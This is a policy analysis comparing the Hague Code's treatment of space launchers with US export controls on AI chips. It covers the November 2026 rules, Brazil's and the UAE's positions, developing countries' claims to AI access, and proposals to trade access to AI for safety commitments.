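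The European Union has written the Code into its export law. The Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2008) requires member states to deny an arms-export licence if approving it would be inconsistent with certain commitments, including those under the Hague Code, the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Although the Code itself is voluntary, inconsistency with it is therefore a mandatory ground for refusal in every EU country. The EU has amended the Common Position since 2008, most recently in 2025.

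The rule also requires a government that refuses a licence to tell the other members and explain why. For the next three years, any member that wants to approve essentially the same sale must first consult that government. The member can still approve the sale, but it has to give its reasons. One government's doubtful reading of the Code could therefore delay a sale from another country.

However, the rule probably has little effect on civilian launchers. It applies to military goods, and to goods with both civilian and military uses only where there are "serious grounds for believing" that armed or security forces will use them. It would cover equipment for the IRGC's launchers, but normally not an engine for a civilian space agency. The Code also requires only vigilance over help with launchers, so a sale that a government approves after careful examination is not "inconsistent" with it.

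The Common Position does not expressly penalise a buyer for staying outside the Code either. It requires governments to consider the buyer's record on non-proliferation, and in particular whether it has joined the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. That part does not mention the Code. An official could still take the Code into account under the general wording, but member states must keep their refusals confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any official has done so.

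The Code could also produce only a limited number of extra refusals. Its 145 subscribers include every MTCR member except Brazil, and those 34 states already apply stricter rules to launchers under the MTCR. The vigilance clause could matter mainly for the other 111, few of which make rocket engines or guidance systems that a launcher programme would want to buy.

Speier thought the Code too lenient on launchers and feared that it would make launcher technology easier to get, the opposite of what the objectors fear. He told Kerr that countries would "venue shop" for the weakest set of rules. A supplier outside the MTCR could help with a launcher, say that it had been vigilant and claim to have met the international standard. There is no more public evidence that the Code has eased access to launcher technology than that it has restricted it, and it could have done both, in different countries.

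### Whether the burden is justified

The reporting duties are easy to defend. They require a space agency to write a few pages a year, so that other governments can recognise a launch they were expecting. A country owes its neighbours this warning even if it believes strongly in its right to use space.

The vigilance clause needs a stronger defence, because it concerns help that some countries badly want. India's use of a launcher stage in the Agni missile shows why suppliers should be careful, and the IRGC's solid-fuel rockets show that the risk remains. A supplier would be careless to ignore such cases even if the Code did not exist.

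But the clause is worded the same for every recipient, whatever it has done to earn trust. Argentina asked others to consider a state's "general behaviour", and Japan suggested that countries with launchers should comply fully with the treaties on weapons of mass destruction. Both were reasonable answers to this problem, though India could not accept Japan's. Either test would have let a country improve its standing through its conduct, whereas under the Code even faithful reporting does not justify a programme.

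Most governments probably take the clause's call for vigilance to include checking the buyer's record, so a careful supplier would treat Argentina and Iran differently without being told to. But the clause gives the buyer no standard to meet and no one to appeal to if a supplier judges it unfairly. The American policy of 2025 has the same weakness. It offers case-by-case treatment to "vetted" partners with strong export controls, which might well include Argentina, but the White House did not publish a list of these partners.

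## What do developing states claim about access to AI, and what is withheld from them?

Developing countries often complain that a few rich states and companies are keeping the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) to themselves. Part of the complaint is about US export controls on the chips that the most capable AI systems run on. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to about 45 countries, including Brazil. Withholding advanced chips, or large-scale access to them, through export controls or licensing is called compute denial. But roughly three-quarters of the world's countries are not on the American list. Most poor countries may lawfully buy the chips but lack the money, electricity or engineers to make much use of them.

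### What the chips do

An AI language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict text. To train the model, the computer processes a huge amount of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips under export control, suit this work because each can do thousands of multiplications at once.

A common rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic, C, that training takes:

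C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, about the size of one that Meta released in 2024, needs roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, might do 400 trillion useful operations a second on this job. At that rate, one H100 would take about 500 years, 750 would take eight months, and 50,000 would take under four days.

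Producing one answer from a finished model takes far less arithmetic than training it, but the work continues for as long as people use the model, so a popular service also needs many chips.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that "remote access" generally means using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. A university in Nairobi, for example, can rent chips in Frankfurt. This saves it the cost of a building and a power supply, but it usually pays in foreign currency and cannot stop the provider, or the provider's government, from cutting it off.

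American rules rate a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips*, the main category of controlled chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 if the chip's performance per unit of area is high enough.

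### Where the computing power is

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the group's database of large AI clusters, China had about 15 per cent, and all other countries together had about 10 per cent. These shares are rough because the database covered only a small part of the world's AI computing, and they have probably changed since the estimate was made in March 2025. Researchers at Oxford University found in the same year that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

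A map of data centres does not show who can use them. A Brazilian company can rent chips in Virginia, while a data centre in Malaysia may mainly serve customers abroad. The United States is now worried about the second possibility.

### The 2025 rule that never took hold

The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because China was getting round the controls through firms and ports in other countries (Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*).

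In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It put every country into one of three groups. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could go on buying chips almost freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, along with Macau, could not buy them at all. The rest, including India, Brazil and most of Africa, were in a middle group whose imports were capped.

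The cap was 790 million TPP for each country up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Approved data-centre companies could exceed it, and small orders did not need a licence. Most poor countries could not have afforded anywhere near that many chips. The cap would have mattered to India, Brazil or a Gulf state that wanted to train models as large as the leading American ones.

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the rule would keep the technology from adversaries "while we continue to broadly share the benefits with partner countries". Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called it "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would do nothing for American security (Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025)). American partners and allies also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

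In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained law until November 2026, when a new rule repealed it. Complaints that cite the three groups or the cap as current restrictions are therefore out of date. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the new rule also ended a control on exporting the weights of the largest unpublished models. American export law is therefore now looser on finished models than the Biden administration intended.

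### The rules since November 2026

The rule now in force comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. It combines a list of countries with a test that applies to data centres anywhere in the world.

| Destination | Does an exporter need a licence for advanced chips? |
|---|---|
| 22 countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Yes, and also for companies based there that operate abroad |
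| Other countries that BIS lists over national security or missile technology | Yes, with exceptions for some partners |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Yes, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, but BIS expects to approve, and listed recipients need none |
| Everywhere else, including India and most of Africa | Only if a data centre sells large amounts of computing to companies from the first row |

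Companies in Egypt, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia need American permission to import AI chips, partly because these countries are on the missile-technology list. None of the three has joined the Hague Code, but the chip rules do not depend on membership.

Under a new test for data centres, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in an embargoed country or Macau. TechCrunch calculates that this is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several linked sites. If an operator won't disclose enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew the data centre was serving a prohibited one.

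The controls can therefore still affect a country outside the list. An Indian or Kenyan operator may buy any number of chips for local customers, but its supplier needs a licence if the operator plans to rent a thousand of them to a Chinese company. Chinese customers could have helped pay for a data centre that local demand would not support. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says the promise of case-by-case review suggests that BIS will be open to granting licences, but that the rule does not settle what officials will consider.

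The rule's legal basis is also open to dispute. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the seller does not ship anything to the user. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to widen its powers over remote access, apparently assuming it needed the legislation. Companies and governments can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

### Why the United States restricts chips

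American officials are mainly worried about China. In its announcement, BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Último Segundo's *EUA passam a exigir licença para venda de chips avançados ao Brasil* (2026) reports a warning in the rule's text that rented computing could be used to train models for military and intelligence work. The Commerce Department gives cyber espionage, weapons development and disinformation as examples.

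Members of Congress add a commercial aim. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). This helps critics who suspect that the controls protect American industry as well as national security. The two aims are hard to separate because a lead in AI would also be useful to the military.

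The security case is strongest for China and Russia, which have large armed forces and the engineers to exploit the chips. It is weaker for several others on the embargo list. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names the Central African Republic, Eritrea and Haiti among them, and Haiti, for example, is not seen as a likely developer of frontier AI models. These countries are listed because of arms embargoes unrelated to AI. The restriction probably affects them little for now, because they could not afford many advanced chips anyway, but it would hinder a donor who wanted to build them a data centre.

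### Brazil on the list

BIS says that Brazil and the four South-East Asian countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there could end up serving China. This worry is an old one for Malaysia and Singapore because both are centres of the electronics trade. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

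Brazil is a more surprising choice. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for giving no reason for including Brazil. It suggests that the most likely reason is a very large data centre under construction at the port of Pecém, in the north-east, planned by TikTok, which is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. This is plausible because the new test closely fits such a project, but BIS has not confirmed it.

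Brazilian importers do not face a ban, but BIS will consider each application separately, looking at Brazil's export controls and how far its authorities cooperate with the United States, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). A supplier needs no licence to send chips to the Brazilian branch of an American company, only monthly reports, but a Brazilian-owned data centre has to wait for permission. The exemption makes sense if the only concern is Chinese control, because Washington can supervise an American parent company more easily. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over Brazilian ones in Brazil.

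The rule also puts pressure on governments. The United States says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, tighter controls on other chips or a move to a less favourable country group. So Brazil's officials may have to police Chinese customers for the United States if they want Brazilian companies to receive chips.

Juliana Antonelli, who directs a Brazilian institute, accepts in *Entre Washington e Pequim* (Antonelli, 2026) that the American security argument is serious and that no country has to hand strategic technology to an adversary. She still objects that Brazil's freedom to decide on its own infrastructure now depends on a foreign power, and that the list signals distrust. Her newspaper column is not a government position, but it presents the sovereignty complaint fairly because it acknowledges the American concern.

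### Better terms for the Emirates, and older chips for China

A government can improve its terms of access, as the United Arab Emirates did in July 2026. A rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lifted missile-related restrictions on the Emirates and moved them into a country group that usually contains close American allies. BIS's reasons included the Emirates' support for American military operations.

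The UAE's move to Country Group A mostly benefits a short list of recipients. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* says that Emirati government agencies, eight American companies and two Emirati ones, G42 and Core42, can receive advanced chips without a licence. The approval for G42 and Core42 lasts only 270 days, until about April 2027, after which they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to remain on the list. Other Emirati companies still need a licence.

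The Emirates also paid for their access by committing, under a framework signed with the United States in May 2025, to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure (Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*). In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. Few developing countries could offer Washington comparable money or military help.

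China, the main target of the controls, can buy some advanced chips too. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar processors case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity that goes to American customers. Chips that pass through the United States on their way to China also incur a 25 per cent tariff.

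Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these older chips to China in the three months to 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, confirmed the decision in November but did not explain it (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). American law was one obstacle, and China has itself been limiting imports so that its companies will use Chinese processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission to enter.

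Even so, China condemned the November rule, and its commerce ministry promised unspecified "countermeasures" to protect national sovereignty, security and development interests (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). China's complaint about denied access is less convincing while it keeps out hundreds of thousands of approved chips. But it can reasonably answer that a country shouldn't build its AI industry on supplies that another government can stop.

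### The American AI Exports Program

The United States also promotes AI exports through the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. Officials now call the program American SI Exports, for "super intelligence". *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) says that approved groups may get faster export licence reviews, priority access to federal credit and help from American diplomats.

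By mid-November 2026 the department had chosen 33 groups (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft and IBM (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, 2026).

According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, each proposal must name a target country or region, identify the foreign competition there and explain how a sale would serve American interests. A proposal does better if American involvement could sway a buyer who might otherwise choose Chinese technology. A proposal to sell to a poor country is therefore weaker if no Chinese company is competing to sell there.

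In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) want the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft, not merely to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. This matters for developing countries because those deals are with customers who can pay. Federal credit could extend the programme to poorer buyers, but they would have to repay the loans.

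### Countries that the law does not stop

Most African and Latin American countries do not need a licence for chips that serve their own people. A cluster of 750 H100s would cost over 20 million dollars at a commonly reported price of about 30,000 dollars each, excluding the building, network and staff. It would draw about a megawatt, including cooling. A cluster of 50,000 would need about 70 megawatts, and a few small African states cannot generate that much.

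About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home, and the International Telecommunication Union estimated in 2025 that 2.2 billion people worldwide were still offline. Researchers who have electricity and an internet connection often can't get enough computing power. The UN Development Programme has reported that only about 5 per cent of Africa's AI specialists have access to the computing power they need.

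| Main barrier | Examples | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition or likely refusal | Iran, North Korea, Russia | A change in American policy |
| A licence | Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan | Approval, or a supplier beyond the reach of American rules |
| Money, power or skills | Most of sub-Saharan Africa | Investment, training and cheaper computing |

Export controls and shortages of electricity or money can overlap. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is under an arms embargo and also very short of electricity, so lifting American chip controls would not by itself give it an AI industry. A bank may hesitate to finance a data centre if licensing could delay its chips by months. Still, ending the controls would help Brazil or Pakistan much more than Malawi.

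### What developing states ask for

Governments' claims about AI extend beyond the dispute over chips. In Havana in September 2023, the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, rejected "technological monopolies" that hold back its members' development. The complaint was about technology in general and covered companies as well as export controls.

China led the first UN resolution devoted to helping poorer countries develop AI. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024, with more than 140 co-sponsors and American support. It calls for international cooperation on training, infrastructure and technical help, and for an open, fair and non-discriminatory business environment. China can cite that last phrase against American export controls, but the resolution does not oblige anyone to sell chips, which is probably why the United States could accept it.

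That September, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. On AI, it called for an international scientific panel, a regular global dialogue among governments, and ideas for voluntary funding to help developing countries, but it did not set up a fund.

The African Union's AI strategy, published in July 2024, calls for an "Africa-centric" approach, with more computing infrastructure, African data and trained people, including for work in African languages. Much of this is for African governments themselves to carry out. In April 2025, the declaration from an African summit in Kigali proposed a $60 billion AI fund from public, private and charitable sources, but the money had not been raised.

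At a summit in Paris in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governing AI also meant "ensuring access to all". He named computing power, talent, data and money as the things developing countries most lacked. India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and gave one of its working groups the task of "democratizing AI resources". The summit produced a voluntary charter on spreading AI more widely. India has meanwhile bought much of what it wants, and a government scheme offers Indian researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 GPUs at subsidised prices.

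Brazil puts more weight on who makes the rules. When it chaired the BRICS group of large emerging economies in July 2025, the leaders issued a statement placing the UN at the centre of AI governance and asking for fair access for developing countries. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva warned against AI becoming the privilege of a few countries. He said this sixteen months before BIS put Brazil on its list, so the new licence requirement can't have caused Brazil's position, though it is now a concrete example in support of it.

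In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He said AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and mentioned the shortage of chips as an obstacle. China speaks for developing countries here, but it is also the world's second AI power and a supplier looking for customers.

### What they have received

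Developing states have made the most progress on their claim to a say in AI governance. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue is due to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. Every UN member can take part, including those without an AI data centre. But the dialogue's chairs only summarise the discussion, and it can't order a government to license an export.

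In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

Training people has been the easiest help to offer because it costs little and raises few security worries. China promised in 2024 to run ten workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. In September 2024, the United States and eight technology companies said they would spend more than 100 million dollars on access to models, computing credits, training and local data. Neither offer gave recipients control over a large supply of chips.

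UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a global fund of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. The entire fund would buy about 100,000 H100 chips, leaving nothing to house or run them. The $3 billion is only slightly more than Nvidia earned in one quarter from selling older chips to China under licence.

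## How well does the comparison between launchers and AI chips hold?

A developing state that objects to American chip controls has a stronger case than India or Brazil had against the Hague Code. Suppliers that joined the Code agreed to be careful with launchers, but the Code did not forbid any sale. The chip rules do stop sales, and chips have many more civilian uses than launchers. The two disputes are most alike in that suppliers would rather provide a service than the technology itself. That service was a cheap launch into orbit twenty-five years ago and is remote use of an AI model now.

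### Who has made the comparison

Writers who compare chip controls with arms control tend to start from nuclear technology. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls the American chip controls of October 2022 the start of a "de facto non-proliferation regime". He likens training an AI model to enriching uranium, because each depends on a scarce input that few can produce. Chips may be easier to control than nuclear technology, since by his count many steps in the chip supply chain have only one manufacturer, while each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group monitors has between 6 and 59.

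Belfield lists the MTCR among comparable arrangements in a footnote to his paper. He also suggests that regulators might one day approve large training runs in advance, as they already do with rocket launches.

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, also uses uranium as his model, and adds CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western countries withheld technology from the Soviet bloc. Two other comparisons come from space. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, say that space exploration left poorer countries behind despite the UN's call for it to benefit all humankind, and they expect the same of AI. Lewis, in *H200*, points to American controls on satellites, which foreign manufacturers exploited by advertising products free of those controls.

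None of these passages discusses the Hague Code. The comparison of AI chips with launchers and the Code is therefore an inference from the two records, as are the judgements below about where it holds.

| | Launchers | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| What a military use requires | A re-entry vehicle and other equipment | Different software and data |
| Who writes the export rules | MTCR members, by consensus | Mainly the US government, with allies' help |
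| Service in place of ownership | A launch on another country's rocket | Rented chips, or remote use of a model |
| Whether the supplier can withdraw the service | Not once the satellite is in orbit | At any time |
| Free substitute | None | Openly released models, which still need some chips |

### Where the two cases match

Suspicion of AI chips has at least as good a technical basis as suspicion of launchers. A launcher needs substantial redesign before it can serve as a missile, but the same chip can, without conversion, train a model to read X-rays one week and to pick targets the next. A rocket's flight path can reveal its purpose, whereas a data centre's electricity use shows only that its chips are busy.

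A chip's owner could, however, use the chip itself to help show that it has not been diverted. Belfield describes a check in which a verifier sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. He says a chip diverted from Europe to China would reply a few microseconds late. The delay would in fact be at least 50 milliseconds, and so easier to detect, because even at the speed of light the signal would need that long to travel an extra 7,500 kilometres each way.

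*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that the United States restricts chip exports to some countries only because it fears the chips will be diverted to China, and that many buyers in those countries would want to prove they were complying with their licences. A Brazilian data centre could use a location check to build a record of compliance. Space agencies got no comparable credit for filing notices under the Hague Code. But a location check cannot show who is renting the chip, which is what the newest American rule is about. O'Keefe adds that nobody yet knows how well these mechanisms would resist a capable adversary.

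Suppliers wrote the rules in both cases, but chip buyers have less chance of gaining a say in them. The MTCR's lists come from a few dozen governments, whereas chip controls come mostly from the United States. Belfield notes that the controls depend on cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, but these are producers too. A 2024 paper for T20 Brasil, a group of think tanks advising the G20, objects that one side makes decisions that affect people everywhere. India was eventually able to join the MTCR and vote on its lists. Foreign governments have no similar way to gain a vote on the US Commerce Department's rules, and the United Arab Emirates obtained better terms this year without getting one.

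Both systems also rely on case-by-case decisions. The Code's first draft left incentives to each supplier's discretion, and American officials now review Brazil's chip applications one by one. A government can't plan a ten-year programme around such decisions. Small buyers are better placed under the chip rules, which, unlike the Code, include published performance thresholds.

Launchers and AI chips are most alike in that a country can receive the service they provide without owning the means to produce it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advises the US government to support useful AI applications abroad, in part to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". The proposed launch consortium followed the same logic, since a country that can have its satellites launched cheaply has less reason to build its own rocket.

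A country that relies on access to a foreign AI model is more dependent on its supplier than one that buys a satellite launch. A satellite in orbit keeps working even if the launching country later falls out with its owner, but a model accessed over the internet works only while the company and its government allow it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT was unavailable in seven UN member states in January 2025, including China, Iran and Venezuela. It also warns that a country could build its public services around a foreign model and then be threatened with losing access.

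Remote access is still very useful. A ministry can use a model to translate documents or write software without building a data centre, and most people will never need to train their own model. Price was an obstacle when Dennis and colleagues wrote. They estimated that moderate use of one leading model, with a million input tokens and a million output tokens, cost about $18 a month, or 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices were already falling quickly, so cost is likely to matter less over time than the risk of losing access.

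### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest difference is that the Hague Code does not deny any country technology. Its counterpart in AI would be a voluntary promise to announce large training runs, which would clearly not be an embargo. Export rules on AI chips correspond to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), and a Brazilian company waiting for a chip licence can identify the rule delaying its order.

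Chips also have much wider civilian uses than launchers. Few organisations in any country need a launcher, and those that do can usually buy a launch. Hospitals, banks, universities and farms may all use AI. Refusing to supply chips therefore does more harm to peaceful activity, which strengthens the peaceful-use objection. O'Keefe, who favours controls, concedes that chips' wide civilian use is the most glaring flaw in his comparison between chips and enriched uranium.

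Supporters of controls can answer that the rules cover very few products. Belfield cites an estimate he helped make that the most advanced AI chips are less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Phones, laptops and ordinary servers are unaffected. But losing access to the advanced chips matters more than their small number suggests, because a single data centre can serve millions of people.

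Openly released AI models have no equivalent among launchers. Their developers publish the weights, and anyone can download and run them. A country with complete drawings of a rocket would still need years of manufacturing and testing to copy it. According to Dennis and colleagues, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded such models hundreds of millions of times by early 2025.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Training the 70-billion-weight model described earlier would take months on hundreds of H100 chips. At one byte per weight, the finished model takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100. One chip could therefore run it for a small group of users, though a national service would need many more, and the largest open models do not fit on one chip. An open model is the nearest thing in AI to a satellite already in orbit,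 because the supplier can't take it back.

How much this weakens denial depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Dennis and colleagues judged them "relatively close" in early 2025, but each major release changes the gap. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose open models compete with American ones. The paper accepts that export controls limited Chinese computing power, and attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data.

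A lag of some months may hardly matter to a country that wants AI for schools or clinics, but even a short lag may be serious for one that wants to find or repair software flaws before an attacker does. The supply of open models is also uncertain, because a company can stop publishing its weights, and Dennis and colleagues think rising costs could make such models harder to sustain.

Past controls on other technologies suggest that denying states access delays them. CISSM (2023), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, found that denial had "slowed but rarely stopped" determined states' acquisition of dual-use capabilities, and had spurred them to develop their own. It judged cooperative arrangements, including those for space and missile technology, to be weaker but more successful and sustainable. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's Cold War export controls,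 says that the controls expanded over time, which weakened enforcement, and that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies.

Chip controls may last longer than rocket controls because, Belfield argues, new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, so a state can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. Rocket technology ages much more slowly, and the Soyuz that launched Iran's satellites in 2025 descends from the R-7 of 1957. But Belfield's argument assumes that AI progress will keep requiring more computing power, and he says that major improvements in algorithms would weaken it. DeepSeek is evidence of such improvements. Controls can probably keep a country away from the frontier for as long as suppliers enforce them, but they are much less likely to stop it from matching what frontier systems could do a year earlier.

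### Trading access for restraint

Several writers want to use access to AI as the reward in a safety agreement. The Code's deleted cooperation section took a similar approach to rockets, but it was vague about what suppliers would offer, who would have to provide it and what the recipient would have to give up. The AI proposals are more specific on some of these points.

| Proposal | What is offered | Who must deliver it | What the recipient gives up |
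|---|---|---|---|
| The Code's Ottawa draft, 2001 | Unnamed "co-operative measures" | Any subscribing state "willing and able" | Missile "and/or" launcher programmes |
| O'Keefe, 2024 | Model access, computing capacity, training or cash | States that gain most from AI, in unspecified amounts | Unregulated frontier AI, and help to non-members that would undercut the rules |
| Belfield, 2025 | Permission to import the best chips | The countries that make them | Freedom from outside safety monitoring |
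| Bioni and colleagues, 2026 | Guaranteed access to computing, data and models | The G7 | Nothing specified |

O'Keefe named his plan after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its democratic allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and use export controls to stop non-members from undercutting the rules. Most states willing to accept the terms could join. Poorer members would help design the package of benefits and choose what they wanted from it.

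A member of O'Keefe's group could develop advanced AI as long as it met the safety standards. A similar launcher agreement would have let Brazil keep its rocket if it accepted inspections. A state also would not need a dangerous programme to qualify, which reduces the risk of Abrosimov's "anti-incentives".

The weak point of O'Keefe's proposal is delivery. He would require the states that gain most from AI to contribute, which is firmer than the Ottawa draft, but he does not say how much. He admits that arms-control bodies have often been short of money.

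He also wants to prevent a recipient from breaking its promises and keeping the chips or model weights it had received. That favours services that a supplier can switch off. But the supplier could also cut off an honest member over an unrelated quarrel. Supplying chips or weights instead would protect the recipient from this, but would leave the supplier unprotected if the recipient cheated. Neither option protects both sides, so an agreement would need some outside check on when a supplier may end access.

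Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more closely. A state could import large numbers of the best chips only if a new international agency found that it complied with safety rules. The offer is definite, and the five places that dominate the supply chain (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) could fulfil it. However, the state would gain only permission to buy chips that it could have bought anyway without the controls.

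Dennis and colleagues describe this kind of exchange as a possible form of coercion. A powerful state restricts a technology that trade would have spread, then offers to relax the restriction in return for an agreement that preserves its lead. Belfield expects critics to see an "unfair divide" in his agreement, as they do in the nuclear treaty. He replies that the controls already exist and have firm support in Washington, so his agreement would at least give excluded states a way to regain access. That is a fair answer for China but a poor one for most African countries, which can import chips for their own use without a licence today and would face a new condition under the agreement.

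Dennis and colleagues compare sharing computing power and other resources, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing money, rather than proposing a single bargain. Money is the most flexible for the recipient, but rich countries have a poor record of paying. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. Sharing technology can backfire by convincing a lagging country that it can win a race it would otherwise have left.

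More recent proposals give greater weight to what poorer countries want. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines technology transfer and redistribution of economic gains with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) calls current access "fragile and reversible" and asks the G7 for enforceable guarantees, including binding access rights and clauses to keep services running.

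These guarantees address the fear of being cut off better than O'Keefe's plan does. But Bioni and colleagues ask for no particular restraint in return, so G7 governments would accept a legal duty mainly out of fairness and a general interest in stability. The United States, a G7 member, has rejected much milder forms of international control over AI.

### Whether the bargain is worth making

How we judge these proposals depends partly on why benefits should be shared. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives two reasons. One is that everyone bears some risk from AI and so should share in its benefits. The other is that sharing is one side of a deal. If sharing is a deal, a country with nothing to trade has no claim. If it is owed because everyone bears risk, a poor country is owed help whatever it signs, and a condition looks like an insult, much as India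 thought the Code's treatment of launchers questioned its rights.

Supporters of a bargain can argue that both sides have something to trade. An AI-assisted cyberattack or an engineered disease could harm countries that had no part in building the model. Frontier states need other countries not to become what Belfield calls a "compute haven", a place where developers go to escape safety rules. A country without an AI industry can promise this and give up little now. In exchange, it would get services it could use immediately. Denial alone gives such a country no reason to help enforce the rules, and the record of CoCom suggests that enforcement weakens without willing partners.

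The opposing case is that the promises are unequal. A recipient would change its laws at the start, while the supplier would have to renew its help every year, under later governments that had not made the promise. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to become most contentious when AI matters most strategically, which is when recipients would most need sharing to continue. Few poor countries are close to building a frontier system, so suppliers would gain little restraint from them and might soon tire of paying. China has much more to give up, but subsidised access to American models would hardly persuade it to do so.

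Alternatives further reduce the value of the offer. A government that can download a capable model for free has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for access to a better one, and O'Keefe notes that his plan might have to compete with Chinese technology offered on looser terms.

Wiaterek and Snoeij hope that a large developing country could bargain on behalf of others. They suggest India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote. India has the leverage, but it joined the MTCR without winning anything for the countries still outside, which is a discouraging precedent.

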